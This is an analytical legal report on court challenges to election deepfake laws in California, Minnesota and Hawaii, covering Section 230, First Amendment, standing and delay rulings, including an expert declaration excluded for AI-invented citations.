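Another clause of Section 230 bars any "cause of action" or liability under state law that is inconsistent with the section. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws. It does not limit federal criminal law.

The hard question is usually whether a law treats a platform as a publisher. The Ninth Circuit asks where the platform's legal duty comes from and what it requires. Section 230 bars the claim if the duty comes from the platform's role as a publisher, or if the platform must monitor, remove or alter users' posts to comply. Three of the court's decisions show where the line falls:

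- In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman sued because Yahoo had not removed fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted. She could not sue over the failure to remove them, but she could sue over an employee's promise to do so, because a promise creates a separate duty.
- In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), people whom scam ads on Facebook had cheated could sue Meta for breaking its own terms of service, but not for unfair competition.
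- In *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), victims of child sexual abuse material could not sue over Twitter's failure to remove it. They could sue over its failure to report the material to the authorities promptly, and over a reporting tool that they said was too hard to use.

### Why Mendez held that Section 230 overrides the law

Mendez read his reasons aloud at a hearing on August 5, 2025, and X Corp. quotes the transcript. He found that all three duties treated platforms as publishers. Quoting *Calise*, he said that taking down content is "quintessential publishing conduct". He compared adding a label to editing, because it changes how a post appears. He said the reporting duty "hinges on" the other two, because its purpose is to trigger them.

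The judge's second reason for rejecting the reporting duty was that Section 230 also protects services from liability for giving users the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. He reasoned that a platform that built a reporting tool could still face a lawsuit if the government found the tool inadequate.

The ruling on removal follows closely from Ninth Circuit precedent, but the other parts of the ruling are more open to challenge. A label adds words beside a user's post without changing it, and the Ninth Circuit has sometimes asked whether a platform could comply without changing what users posted. The court's second reason is weaker still, because the clause it relies on protects a service that offers a blocking tool, while AB 2655 punished a service that failed to offer one. California could also cite *Doe 1* to defend a duty to provide a usable reporting tool,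 though the tool would achieve little if platforms could ignore the reports.

Mendez also found that the law could not be split up, so he struck down the whole statute. He justified a permanent injunction by finding that compliance would be "nearly impossible" because platforms cannot know everything that so many politicians have said. He cited at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections and possibly hundreds of thousands of elected officials nationwide.

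Those numbers overstate the problem. By X Corp.'s own breakdown, about 540 of the 866 are county and city clerks, whom the statute classed as elections officials, not candidates. A fake of an elected official counted only if it showed the official doing something that influenced a California election. The law also required knowledge or recklessness, so a platform that honestly could not tell whether a clip was real had a defense.

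The stronger objection is that AB 2655 exposed platforms to lawsuits for leaving posts up but carried no penalty for taking them down. Users upload about 12,000 hours of video to Rumble every day, and the company relies on human reviewers to check it, according to the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), which the legal group Alliance Defending Freedom filed for Rumble, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, jointly with Kohls's lawyers. Facing that liability and that much video, a company would probably remove many lawful posts to be safe.

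Legislators knew about the conflict with Section 230. The first version of the bill said it did not alter any rights under that law, but they deleted this language a month later. A state senate committee then warned that the bill would "likely" face a Section 230 challenge.

A state that loses on First Amendment grounds, as California did with AB 2839, can try a narrower law. But if Mendez is right about Section 230, a state cannot make platforms remove users' deepfakes, however narrowly it defines them, unless Congress changes the federal statute.

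### Did the court strike the law down?

Accounts of the outcome differ. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, says on its case page that the court "did not address that law" because California had already agreed not to enforce it. Spoto (2025), in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, reported the day after the hearing that Mendez had ruled against the law for both the platforms and the content creators.

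The court record shows that Mendez did rule on AB 2655, but only on the platforms' Section 230 claims:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 5 | Mendez ruled from the bench that Section 230 overrides AB 2655. |
| August 20 | He entered a written judgment declaring the law unlawful and permanently barring its enforcement against X Corp. and Rumble. He said he would not reach their constitutional claims "at this time". |
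| August 28 | He approved an agreement between the state and Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. California promised not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 covers, and the creators agreed that he need not decide their constitutional claims. |
| August 29 | He issued his opinion striking down AB 2839. |

The institute's statement is therefore accurate only about Kohls's own claims and the August 29 opinion. California made its promise after it lost to the platforms.

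The description of AB 2655 as "struck down" also needs qualifying, because the injunction protects only two companies. Other platforms, such as Facebook and YouTube, depend on the state's promise not to enforce the law. Like the AB 2839 injunction, that promise does not bind candidates, and local prosecutors did not make it. A candidate or local prosecutor could therefore still sue one of these platforms, which would then raise Section 230 as a defense.

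### The state's case on appeal

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on September 19, 2025, and filed its opening brief on January 12, 2026. MediaPost's *California To Court* reported that the state wants the appeals court to reinstate AB 2655. The state's opponents answered on March 11. California did not appeal the AB 2839 judgment, according to Alliance Defending Freedom.

The state's central claim is that publishers make editorial choices, and AB 2655 gave platforms no such choice. Once a user reported a deepfake that met the law's definition, the platform had to act whether or not it wanted to. Any penalty would therefore be for breaking the statute, not for an editorial decision.

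X Corp. replied that this gets Section 230 backward, because a law that dictates what a site must remove punishes it for publishing what it leaves up. If the state were right, it could require platforms to delete any category of speech by defining it in a statute. The Ninth Circuit has also applied Section 230 to claims under statutes, including in *Calise*. This objection is the most serious difficulty for the state, and calling the duty "statutory" does not resolve it.

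California also argued that platforms only had to respond to reports of deepfakes, not search for them. That is mostly true, but platforms did have to find "substantially similar" posts. In any case, Ninth Circuit precedent covers decisions to remove content as well as duties to monitor it.

The state's comparison with bookstores is stronger. A state can punish a store for knowingly selling child sexual abuse material that it did not create. The law traditionally treats the store as a distributor, which is liable only if it has some knowledge of the content, and AB 2655 also required knowledge or recklessness. Most federal appeals courts to consider the question have held that Section 230 protects distributors as well as publishers. The Ninth Circuit has not decided it, so California can still argue there that distributors are not protected. But child sexual abuse material is illegal to sell,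 while many political deepfakes are protected speech.

Finally, the state pointed to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law that requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. X Corp. answered that the Act is a federal criminal statute, which Section 230 does not affect. That answer is incomplete, because the Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act's removal duty through civil proceedings. A stronger answer is that Section 230 is a federal law, so only Congress can make exceptions to it.

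### Whether it matters that the law offered only injunctions

AB 2655 let people seek court orders but not damages. One could reasonably argue that such a law should survive Section 230, which protects sites from ruinous liability for millions of posts they cannot check. An order to remove one post is a small burden by comparison.

The text of Section 230 makes that argument difficult, because its main clause does not mention damages and its clause on state law bars a "cause of action" as well as liability. X Corp. argued that being subject to an injunction is itself a form of liability. The California Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), after a lawyer won a judgment over reviews on Yelp and a lower court ordered the site to remove them. Three of the seven justices concluded that Section 230 barred the order, and a fourth agreed with the result. The dissenters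 distinguished holding a site liable from ordering it to carry out a judgment. Their reasoning applies less well to AB 2655, because a candidate could sue the platform without first winning a case against the person who made the deepfake.

A Ninth Circuit ruling of August 2026 in a different case, *California v. Meta*, may help the state a little. The court held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not immunity from suit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A platform that loses an early Section 230 motion therefore cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticized the decision for exposing platforms of every size to long and expensive lawsuits. California could cite the ruling against Mendez's concern about the "looming threat" of litigation, but it does not resolve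 his main point, that the duties themselves treat platforms as publishers.

### Platforms' editorial choices after *Moody v. NetChoice*

Rumble and the creators asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the judgment on First Amendment grounds even if it disagrees with the district court about Section 230. The platforms' First Amendment argument rests largely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly analyzed the facial challenges. Justice Kagan also wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper does. Justice Alito, writing for himself and two other justices, called that discussion nonbinding.

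The principle fits Rumble well. Its policy allows political content unless a post breaks a specific rule, such as its ban on inciting violence, and it does not label users' posts because it does not want to express a view on them. AB 2655 would have overridden both choices. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, California conceded in the trial court that the law affected platforms' expression and had to pass strict scrutiny.

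A state could still argue that AB 2655 differs from the laws in *Moody*. Texas and Florida wanted platforms to carry more speech to change the balance of opinion on those platforms, while AB 2655 covered only convincing fakes that a platform knew about. That is a good argument that AB 2655 was narrower, but it does not show that leaving a post up is any less of an editorial choice than removing it.

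Later cases show how much evidence *Moody* requires. Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) explains that in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block California's limits on algorithmic feeds for children. The trade group NetChoice had not shown how each company's feed worked or what it expressed, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reported that in 2026 a federal judge went further, ruling that algorithms are not protected speech when they predict what users will find interesting. The Florida case is heading for trial, according to Masnick, who writes about technology law at Techdirt.

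These rulings pose less of a threat to X and Rumble. The feed cases concern automated ranking, while AB 2655 concerned whether platforms keep or label particular posts. The two companies also sued over the law's effect on their own services and submitted evidence about their moderation.

The platforms argue that posts are someone else's speech under Section 230 and that their selection of posts is their own speech under *Moody*, which can look contradictory. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. That reasoning is of limited help to California because AB 2655 did not regulate recommendations. It made platforms responsible for users' posts, whether or not an algorithm had promoted them.

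If the Ninth Circuit reaches the First Amendment question, California will have to defend the law under strict scrutiny. The challengers argue that the state has not identified any voter who was deceived, and that its own expert called the effects on voter trust "understudied." They also note that the law exempted smaller platforms such as Truth Social and Parler, even though a legislative committee had thought these platforms might be the source of most of the concern.

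### Where the appeal stands

The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the appeal, No. 25-6138. In August 2026 the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute page listed no oral argument or decision. NetChoice (2026) has filed a brief supporting the platforms.

If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Mendez about Section 230, it can leave the First Amendment questions undecided, and California's promise to the creators will stay in place. If it vacates the judgment on that issue, the promise ends. The constitutional claims would return to the trial court unless the Ninth Circuit decided them itself.

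## Minnesota's criminal ban and the limits on who may sue

Minnesota's election deepfake law, unlike California's laws, carries jail time, and it is still enforceable. Christopher Kohls, who won the case against California's AB 2839, sued to block the Minnesota law together with Mary Franson, a Minnesota state representative. X Corp., which won the case against California's AB 2655, sued separately. No court has decided whether Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment. Judges have found that Kohls and X had not shown that the law threatened them, and that Franson, whom it arguably did threaten, waited too long to ask for a preliminary injunction.

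### What the law prohibits

The legislature passed Minn. Stat. § 609.771 in May 2023 and amended it in 2024. Minnesota Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* gives the current text. A person commits a crime by disseminating a deepfake, or by agreeing to disseminate one, if all of these are true:

- The person knows that the item is a deepfake or recklessly disregards whether it is.
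- The individual it depicts did not consent.
- The person intends to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election.
- The dissemination happens within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting has started for a primary or general election.

The law defines a deepfake as a recording, image or similar item so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows real speech or conduct. Its production must also have depended substantially on technical means rather than on a human impersonator's skill. The person depicted does not have to be a candidate, so a forged celebrity endorsement could count.

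The 2024 amendments removed the law's original coverage period, the 90 days before any election, although judges and reporters have described them as adding to it. For general elections, the ban now starts when absentee voting opens, usually 46 days before the election, so it probably covers less of the campaign than it did in 2023. The amendments also raised the required mental state. The 2023 law covered anyone who "reasonably should know" that a clip was fake, which could have included someone who carelessly reposted it.

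A first offense normally carries up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The maximum rises to 364 days and $3,000 if the person intended to cause violence or bodily harm, and to five years and $10,000 if the person has another conviction under the law from the previous five years. Since 2024, a candidate for state or local office who is convicted also forfeits the nomination or office, and anyone convicted becomes ineligible for appointment to a range of offices.

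The attorney general, county and city attorneys, the person depicted, and a candidate whom the deepfake is likely to injure can also seek a court order against someone who is violating the law or is about to. Unlike AB 2839, this provision does not let ordinary viewers sue, and it does not allow damages.

As written, Minnesota's law is an outright ban, like those of Maryland and Texas. It has no exception for labeled deepfakes, parody, satire or news, and it exempts only broadcasters and cable systems that federal law requires to carry a candidate's ad. But federal judges have read its definition of a deepfake to exclude parody, and they treated a label as good evidence that a video was parody. Courts have not decided whether a plain "made with AI" label would protect a realistic fake that is not a joke.

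### Why Franson could sue and Kohls could not

Kohls and Franson sued Attorney General Keith Ellison and the county attorney of Douglas County, where Franson lives, on September 27, 2024. Two weeks later they asked for a preliminary injunction. Judge Laura Provinzino denied the request in the *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025). The Eighth Circuit affirmed her ruling on February 9, 2026, in *Kohls v. Ellison*, an opinion by Chief Judge Colloton (2026).

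Nobody had threatened either plaintiff with prosecution, so to sue, each had to show that the statute arguably covered something they intended to post. Provinzino concluded that the statute cannot cover parody, because it covers only clips that a reasonable person would believe, and the Supreme Court defines parody as speech that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts.

Kohls lost because of that conclusion. He had put the word "PARODY" in the titles of his Kamala Harris ad and of a second video, an imaginary phone call between Harris and Governor Tim Walz. Both also carried a notice that sounds or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated. Provinzino held that no reasonable person would mistake videos with those labels for real ones, and that the law therefore did not threaten him.

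Franson had shared the same Harris video, but from Elon Musk's post on X, which had no parody label, and she did not add one. Provinzino held that a reasonable person could believe the video without a label. The state argued that the video was too implausible to fool anyone even without a label, but the state's own expert had testified that people often cannot tell whether deepfakes are real, and there was evidence that Newsom and Senator Amy Klobuchar had thought the video realistic. Franson had also shared an image of Walz waving so hard that his forearms flew off, and Provinzino was "quite confident" that nobody would believe it.

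She gave no weight to the county attorney's declaration that he did not currently intend to enforce the law, because he could change his mind and had pointed to no official policy against enforcement.

The Eighth Circuit rejected two arguments that Kohls made on appeal. He argued that he also posted videos without parody labels, but he had given the trial court no evidence of any. He also argued that the law would reduce his income by discouraging others from sharing his work, but users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and he had not identified anyone the law had deterred.

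The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents the two plaintiffs, asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. It objected that "parody" appears in the title of Kohls's post and not in the video, while the statutory test depends only on how realistic the video is. The objection has some merit, because on the court's reading the same file can be lawful when Kohls posts it and arguably criminal when Franson does, although the definition of a deepfake does not mention titles or captions. The court's stronger reply is that viewers see a video together with its title, and the test is what a reasonable viewer would believe. But a title is easily lost, as this one was when Musk shared the video.

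### Why a 16-month delay defeated Franson

Franson had standing, but she still had to show that she would suffer irreparable harm without an immediate order. This is usually easy in speech cases, since the Supreme Court has held that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable harm. Provinzino relied instead on *Hotchkiss v. Cedar Rapids Community School District*, a 2024 decision in which the Eighth Circuit held that unreasonable delay can defeat a request for a preliminary injunction even in a First Amendment case, on the theory that someone who waits that long cannot need urgent help. The delay there was also 16 months.

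Provinzino counted from May 26, 2023, when Walz signed the bill, to October 11, 2024, when Franson asked for the injunction. Franson offered several explanations:

- She said she had not known how broad the law was until July 29, 2024, when she saw another legislator's post on X warning about it. Provinzino found this argument "especially hollow" because Franson had voted for the bill.
- Her lawyer said that the ban had not applied in 2023 because there were no elections. There were state and local elections that year. On appeal she narrowed the argument to federal elections, but she had described her practice as sharing videos of "real politicians" in general.
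- She said that the 2024 amendments had restarted the clock. The Eighth Circuit answered that they had not changed the basic prohibition, which was what she wanted to block.

The answer about the amendments is the least satisfying. The rule that convicted state and local candidates forfeit their office took effect on July 1, 2024, and clearly matters to a sitting legislator such as Franson. She opposed the amendments and asked for an injunction about three months after they took effect. A request aimed only at the forfeiture rule might have fared better, though neither court addressed that possibility.

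Provinzino's second reason was that Franson's harm was partly "self-inflicted" because she had voted for the 2023 bill. The Eighth Circuit did not adopt this reasoning and mentioned her vote only to show that she knew about the law from the start.

Kohls's delay looked worse because he had challenged California's AB 2839 on the day Newsom signed it and did not explain why he took more than a year to challenge Minnesota's law.

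Because of the delay, Franson lost only temporary protection. Provinzino wrote that a ruling on her constitutional claims "will eventually be made", and the Eighth Circuit said the trial court could still consider a permanent injunction despite the delay. The appeals court also said the case could probably have reached a final decision during the year the appeal took. The plaintiffs had instead agreed to pause it. Their lawyer told the appeals judges that they wanted guidance on the constitutional questions, and Colloton replied that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" it does not need to give.

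Delay can now hurt other challenges to Minnesota laws. In July 2026 a federal judge cited Provinzino's ruling in denying an emergency order to xAI, Musk's AI company, which had waited nearly three months to challenge the state's ban on AI-made nude images. An appeals court later temporarily blocked that law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

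### The expert who cited articles that do not exist

Ellison's office supported the law with declarations from two professors on the dangers of deepfakes. One of them, Jeff Hancock, who directs Stanford's Social Media Lab, had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft his declaration. The model invented two academic articles and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock normally checks citations with reference software when he writes for journals, but he did not check these, and the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed the errors.

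Provinzino excluded the declaration the same day she denied the injunction, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota). She noted "the irony" of an expert on AI and misinformation making this mistake in a case about the dangers of AI. She accepted that he had not meant to deceive and that Ellison's office had not known about the false citations, and she did not fault him for using AI in research. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that his citing false sources "shatters his credibility" with the court. She refused to let the state file a corrected version and suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they used AI.

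Provinzino noted that the experts' opinions concerned the First Amendment question, which she never reached, so the mistake did not decide the case. Her order applied only to the preliminary injunction request, so it does not expressly prevent the state from offering new expert evidence later.

The declaration of the state's other expert, Jevin West, may matter more. West directs a misinformation research center at the University of Washington and testified about the limits of counterspeech as a response to deepfakes. The plaintiffs called his testimony conclusory and said it contradicted his 2020 book. Provinzino admitted the testimony, finding that the plaintiffs had quoted the book selectively. West's testimony about users who cannot tell what is real also helped Franson establish standing against the state.

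### X Corp.'s suit

X Corp. sued Ellison in 2025. According to AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*, the company argued that the law is unconstitutional because it is vague and overbroad, restricts speech based on its content, interferes with platforms' editorial judgment, and is a prior restraint, meaning it stops speech before publication. X also argued that Section 230 overrides the law as applied to platforms.

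Provinzino, who is also the judge in this case, paused the constitutional claims while the Eighth Circuit considered Kohls's appeal, but let the Section 230 claim continue. According to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025), she invited both sides to ask for a ruling on that claim within 30 days and said she would otherwise pause the whole case. X filed its request in August. The appeal ended without a ruling on the constitutional questions.

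On December 2, 2025, Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 claim because X lacked standing. Unlike AB 2655, Minnesota's statute puts no duties on platforms as such, so X had to show that it might commit the crime itself. According to the ruling, quoted at length in Goldman's (2025) *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, X had not shown that it ever received a report of a deepfake, so Provinzino could not conclude that it spread them knowingly or recklessly. X also had not shown that it intended to hurt a candidate or sway an election. Its account of its moderation, which leaves most corrections to users through Community Notes, suggested that it did not care why people posted deepfakes. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that X's lawyer admitted the lack of intent at the hearing.

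The statute also covers anyone who agrees to disseminate a deepfake, and a platform's terms of service could in theory count as such an agreement. Provinzino found nothing in X's terms to suggest that X or its users had entered into them for that purpose.

The ruling helps platforms in one respect, because the reasoning that blocked X's suit would also help X defend against a prosecution. Musk might have had an easier time suing in his own name, since sharing his unlabeled post was enough to give Franson standing.

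X has since filed an amended complaint, and Ellison has asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The Eighth Circuit denied Kohls and Franson's petition for rehearing, and the trial court is holding their case for possible coordination with X's, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page by their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

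### How the law has gone untested

A satirist who labels a video as parody cannot challenge the law because the law does not cover parody. A strong defense against prosecution therefore weakens the satirist's case for standing. But that reading of the statute comes from a federal court, and Minnesota's courts do not have to follow it. A prosecutor elsewhere in the state could read the definition more broadly, and a state judge might agree. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), a legal group that supported the petition for rehearing, urged the court to let creators make political satire without fear of prosecution.

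The standing rules usefully keep judges from striking down laws on behalf of people those laws do not affect, and a ruling that labeled parody is legal gives satirists some protection. That protection is awkward, though, because Minnesota never ordered Kohls to label his videos, yet the label is now the main thing that makes them safe. A satirist who thinks, as Mendez did, that a label ruins the joke would have to risk posting without one. A federal judge in Hawaii was more willing to let satirists sue.

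Several people could still get a ruling on the merits. Franson can if her case goes to final judgment. Kohls might establish standing with evidence that he has posted, or plans to post, realistic videos without a label. The Eighth Circuit expressly allowed the trial court to consider more evidence on this. A new plaintiff with concrete plans to share unlabeled deepfakes could also sue. Anyone Minnesota prosecutes can raise the First Amendment as a defense, though that means facing a criminal charge first.

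### How each side would argue the merits

The Eighth Circuit decided only that Provinzino had acted within her discretion when she refused a preliminary injunction because of the delay. It did not hold the statute constitutional, and neither court assessed which side was likely to win.

The challengers can start with *281 Care*, which binds Provinzino. Like the ballot-question law in that case, the deepfake law punishes political speech for its content, and it can carry a jail sentence. Prosecutors need not prove that a deepfake damaged anyone's reputation, misled a voter or concerned anything important. The law requires intent to "influence the result of an election," but most campaign speech has that intent, so the requirement excludes very little. In their original complaint, published by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024), Kohls and Franson call the law a worse danger to truth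 and free elections than the problem it tries to solve.

They could also point to less restrictive alternatives. Most states with election deepfake laws accept a label, and Minnesota would have to explain why it needs a ban. The law also leaves out human impersonators. Someone who recorded a fake confession by mimicking a candidate's voice would not violate it, although voters would hear the same lie. The forfeiture penalty could also remove a candidate whom voters had elected, which the plaintiffs' lawyers consider unconstitutional even if the ban itself is constitutional.

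Ellison has defended the law as a response to a threat to free elections, with limits that protect satire and parody, Fortune reported. He can argue that Minnesota avoided several of the features that led AB 2839 to fail in court. Minnesota's law does not require parodists to add a label, and viewers cannot sue under it. Unlike California's law, it also covers flattering fakes, because their makers may intend to influence the result. That makes viewpoint discrimination harder to prove, but the charge is still possible because a candidate can consent to a flattering fake and few would consent to a damaging one.

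The standing ruling helps Ellison here too. If the statute doesn't cover labeled parody, it threatens less protected speech, which makes the whole law harder to strike down under *Moody*. States United's page *Kohls v. Ellison* emphasizes this part of Provinzino's decision. The group represented Ellison on appeal without charge.

The state can respond to *281 Care* by arguing that whether a candidate spoke certain words is a question of fact. West's testimony could also supply the evidence on counterspeech that Mendez found missing in California. But the state would need to show that counterspeech fails in the specific periods the law covers, which is easier to argue for the last weeks before a vote than for the three months before a party convention.

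On balance the challengers have the stronger case, mainly because of *281 Care* and because a label is an obvious alternative. The Eighth Circuit's August 20 decision in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026), about a separate Minnesota law against election misinformation, also gives them some encouragement. The court reversed a trial judge's refusal to grant a preliminary injunction and exempted the conservative group that sued from the law before the November midterms, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026). That law targets lies about voting, which makes it close to the narrower kind of statute that Mendez had suggested to California.

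## Hawaii's ban with a label exception (Act 191)

Hawaii banned the reckless distribution of election deepfakes for about nine months of every election year, but anyone could avoid the ban by adding a label. Shanlyn Park, a federal trial judge in Honolulu, held the law unconstitutional on January 30, 2026, the last working day before the ban was due to start again, and the state did not appeal. The law failed even though, unlike California's AB 2839, it could apply to fakes that helped a candidate as well as fakes that hurt one, and it let every speaker use the label exception.

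### What the law prohibited

The legislature passed Act 191 in 2024, unanimously in the House and with one vote against in the Senate, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee challenges Hawaii law criminalizing political memes, satire*. The law, in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Distribution of materially deceptive media; prohibited; penalties*, barred people from recklessly distributing materially deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people vote. Prosecutors did not have to show that the fake had fooled or harmed anyone. The ban ran from the first working day of February in each even-numbered year through the general election, so in 2026 it would have lasted from February 2 to November 3.

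Park quoted the definitions in full in her *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2026). Media counted as materially deceptive if it met all of these conditions:

- It was an "advertisement," which Hawaii's campaign law defines as almost any communication that identifies a candidate or ballot question, even by implication, and takes a side.
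- It showed a person saying or doing something that the person had not said or done.
- It would lead a reasonable viewer or listener to believe that the person had.
- Someone had made it with AI or other "digital technology."

A first offense was a petty misdemeanor, and a second within five years was a misdemeanor. An offense intended to cause violence or bodily harm was a felony. The Campaign Spending Commission could impose fines. The penalties also included a ten-year ban on holding public office, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez Case* (2025).

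The person depicted could sue for damages, as could any organization representing voters whom the fake was likely to deceive. They could also ask a court to stop its distribution, as could state and county authorities and any candidate the fake was likely to injure.

The law exempted broadcasters and cable operators that had not helped make the fake, as well as makers of the technology used to create it. Online platforms were exempt for content that others provided, unless the platform knew that the content was deceptive and intended to deceive a Hawaii resident. The law did not exempt parody or satire, although the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, had asked for this. The state's public defender had opposed the bill on First Amendment grounds.

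The label had to tell viewers that someone had manipulated the media by technical means and that it showed something that did not occur. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. On an image, it had to be readable and as large as any other text. Audio needed a spoken label at the beginning and end.

Anyone who made a fake from an existing image or recording also had to cite the original source. That would be hard for a person sharing a meme, who often doesn't know where the picture came from. It is also unclear whether an image that an AI tool generates from a text prompt has an original source. Park did not discuss this requirement separately.

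### Why satirists could sue

The Babylon Bee, which had also challenged California's laws, sued in June 2025 with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. The Bee planned to post altered images of Hawaii candidates like those it makes of national politicians. O'Brien, who opposed Governor Josh Green, wanted to share AI images of him holding signs that read "Free speech is cancelled" and "Satire and parody require labels," and an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing him. Neither plaintiff was willing to add a label.

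Hawaii conceded that the plaintiffs intended to engage in protected political speech but denied that the law applied to it. The state argued that "advertisement" covered only messages that plainly urge a vote for or against a candidate. Park refused to narrow the definition because the Ninth Circuit had declined to do so in a 2015 case. In that case, the attorney general's office had told the Ninth Circuit that narrowing was "unnecessary", according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Plaintiffs' Combined Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). At the December 2025 hearing, the state's lawyer conceded that O'Brien's images, taken out of context, could arguably count as advertisements.

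The state also argued that satire cannot violate the law because a reasonable viewer would not believe it. Park answered that people had mistaken The Bee's articles for real news, and that O'Brien's images looked "remarkably like" Green. She found no exception for satire in the statute, "explicit or implicit." Judge Provinzino had drawn the opposite conclusion from Minnesota's very similar definition. The rulings differ partly because Kohls had labeled his videos as parody, while The Bee refuses to add a label.

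Some of Park's evidence is weak. She relied partly on satirical headlines that later came true, but these do not show that The Bee fooled anyone. A picture can also look exactly like Green without anyone believing that he held up a sign cancelling free speech. These weaknesses hardly matter for standing, because the Ninth Circuit tells judges to accept a plaintiff's arguable reading of a statute. They matter more later in the opinion, where Park accepted that the law would punish a good deal of satire and did not return to what a reasonable viewer would believe.

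The plaintiffs also had to show a credible threat of enforcement, and Park found one for two reasons. The state had never promised not to enforce the law against them, and even if officials held back, candidates and voter organizations could sue after showing only that injury or deception was likely. She wrote that this low bar greatly expanded the "universe of potential complainants." The plaintiffs said that effectively anyone could sue, but the law gave ordinary viewers no such right. Still, it did not define which organizations represent the interest of voters, so the difference from California may be small in practice.

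Hawaii argued that O'Brien faced no threat because she had said she would not post her images while the law was in force. Park rejected this because courts treat self-censorship as an injury.

### Content-based on its face, viewpoint-based in effect

Hawaii conceded that Act 191 regulated speech by subject, since it covered only candidates and ballot questions, and that it treated some speakers differently from others. Park held that the law therefore faced strict scrutiny.

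The state denied that the law discriminated by viewpoint. In a footnote, Park agreed that it did not appear to do so on its face, since it covered advocacy for or against a candidate and any fake that might change votes in either direction. But she thought it would probably discriminate in effect, because "nobody will sue" over a fake that helps them.

That prediction leaves out the other candidates. Green would have had no reason to sue over a fake Trump endorsement that won him votes, but a rival who lost those votes could have sued as a candidate "likely to be injured." Trump could have sued as the person depicted. The legal step is also doubtful, because the Supreme Court held in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) that a neutral law does not become content-based just because it affects some topics more than others, and the same logic should apply to viewpoints.

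The footnote mattered because Mendez had relied on viewpoint discrimination to skip *Moody*'s comparison of valid and invalid applications. Park was unsure whether she could do the same with a law that discriminated only by content and speaker, so she made the comparison "in an abundance of caution." Because Hawaii's law also covered flattering fakes, the challengers could not use viewpoint discrimination to avoid the comparison, but the law's added breadth then counted against the state when Park made it.

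Park also rejected the argument that the law mostly punished unprotected speech. She wrote that defamation and fraud typically require actual harm, while Act 191 required only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk of harm.

### Whether an optional label is compelled speech

Park treated the label requirement as a second content-based rule. She relied on the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which applied strict scrutiny to a transparency law that compelled noncommercial speech. She also repeated Mendez's line that a mandatory label on satire "would kill the joke."

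Hawaii did not dispute that the label compelled speech, according to the plaintiffs' brief. It argued that the label deserved exacting scrutiny, the lighter test for campaign disclosure rules, and that speakers could put it above or below the picture. The plaintiffs replied that disclosure rules help voters track campaign money, whereas this label would make speakers comment on their own message. Park did not discuss exacting scrutiny.

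The state could have argued that Act 191 compelled nobody to use a label, because it was a ban with an exception. The Hawaii Senate Committee on Judiciary's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2838* (2024) described the bill as prohibiting such media "unless the media contains a disclaimer." Danny de Gracia defended the law partly on this ground in *You Don't Have the Right to Use AI Deepfakes in Politics* (2025), published by the Honolulu news site Civil Beat. He pointed out that people who add the label face no punishment.

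But Park was probably right that the label exception compelled speech, because anyone who wanted to share a deepfake had to label it, keep quiet or risk prosecution. If that were not compulsion, a legislature could avoid the rules on compelled speech by rewriting any mandatory label as an exception to a ban. The headline of The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, also calls the label a requirement.

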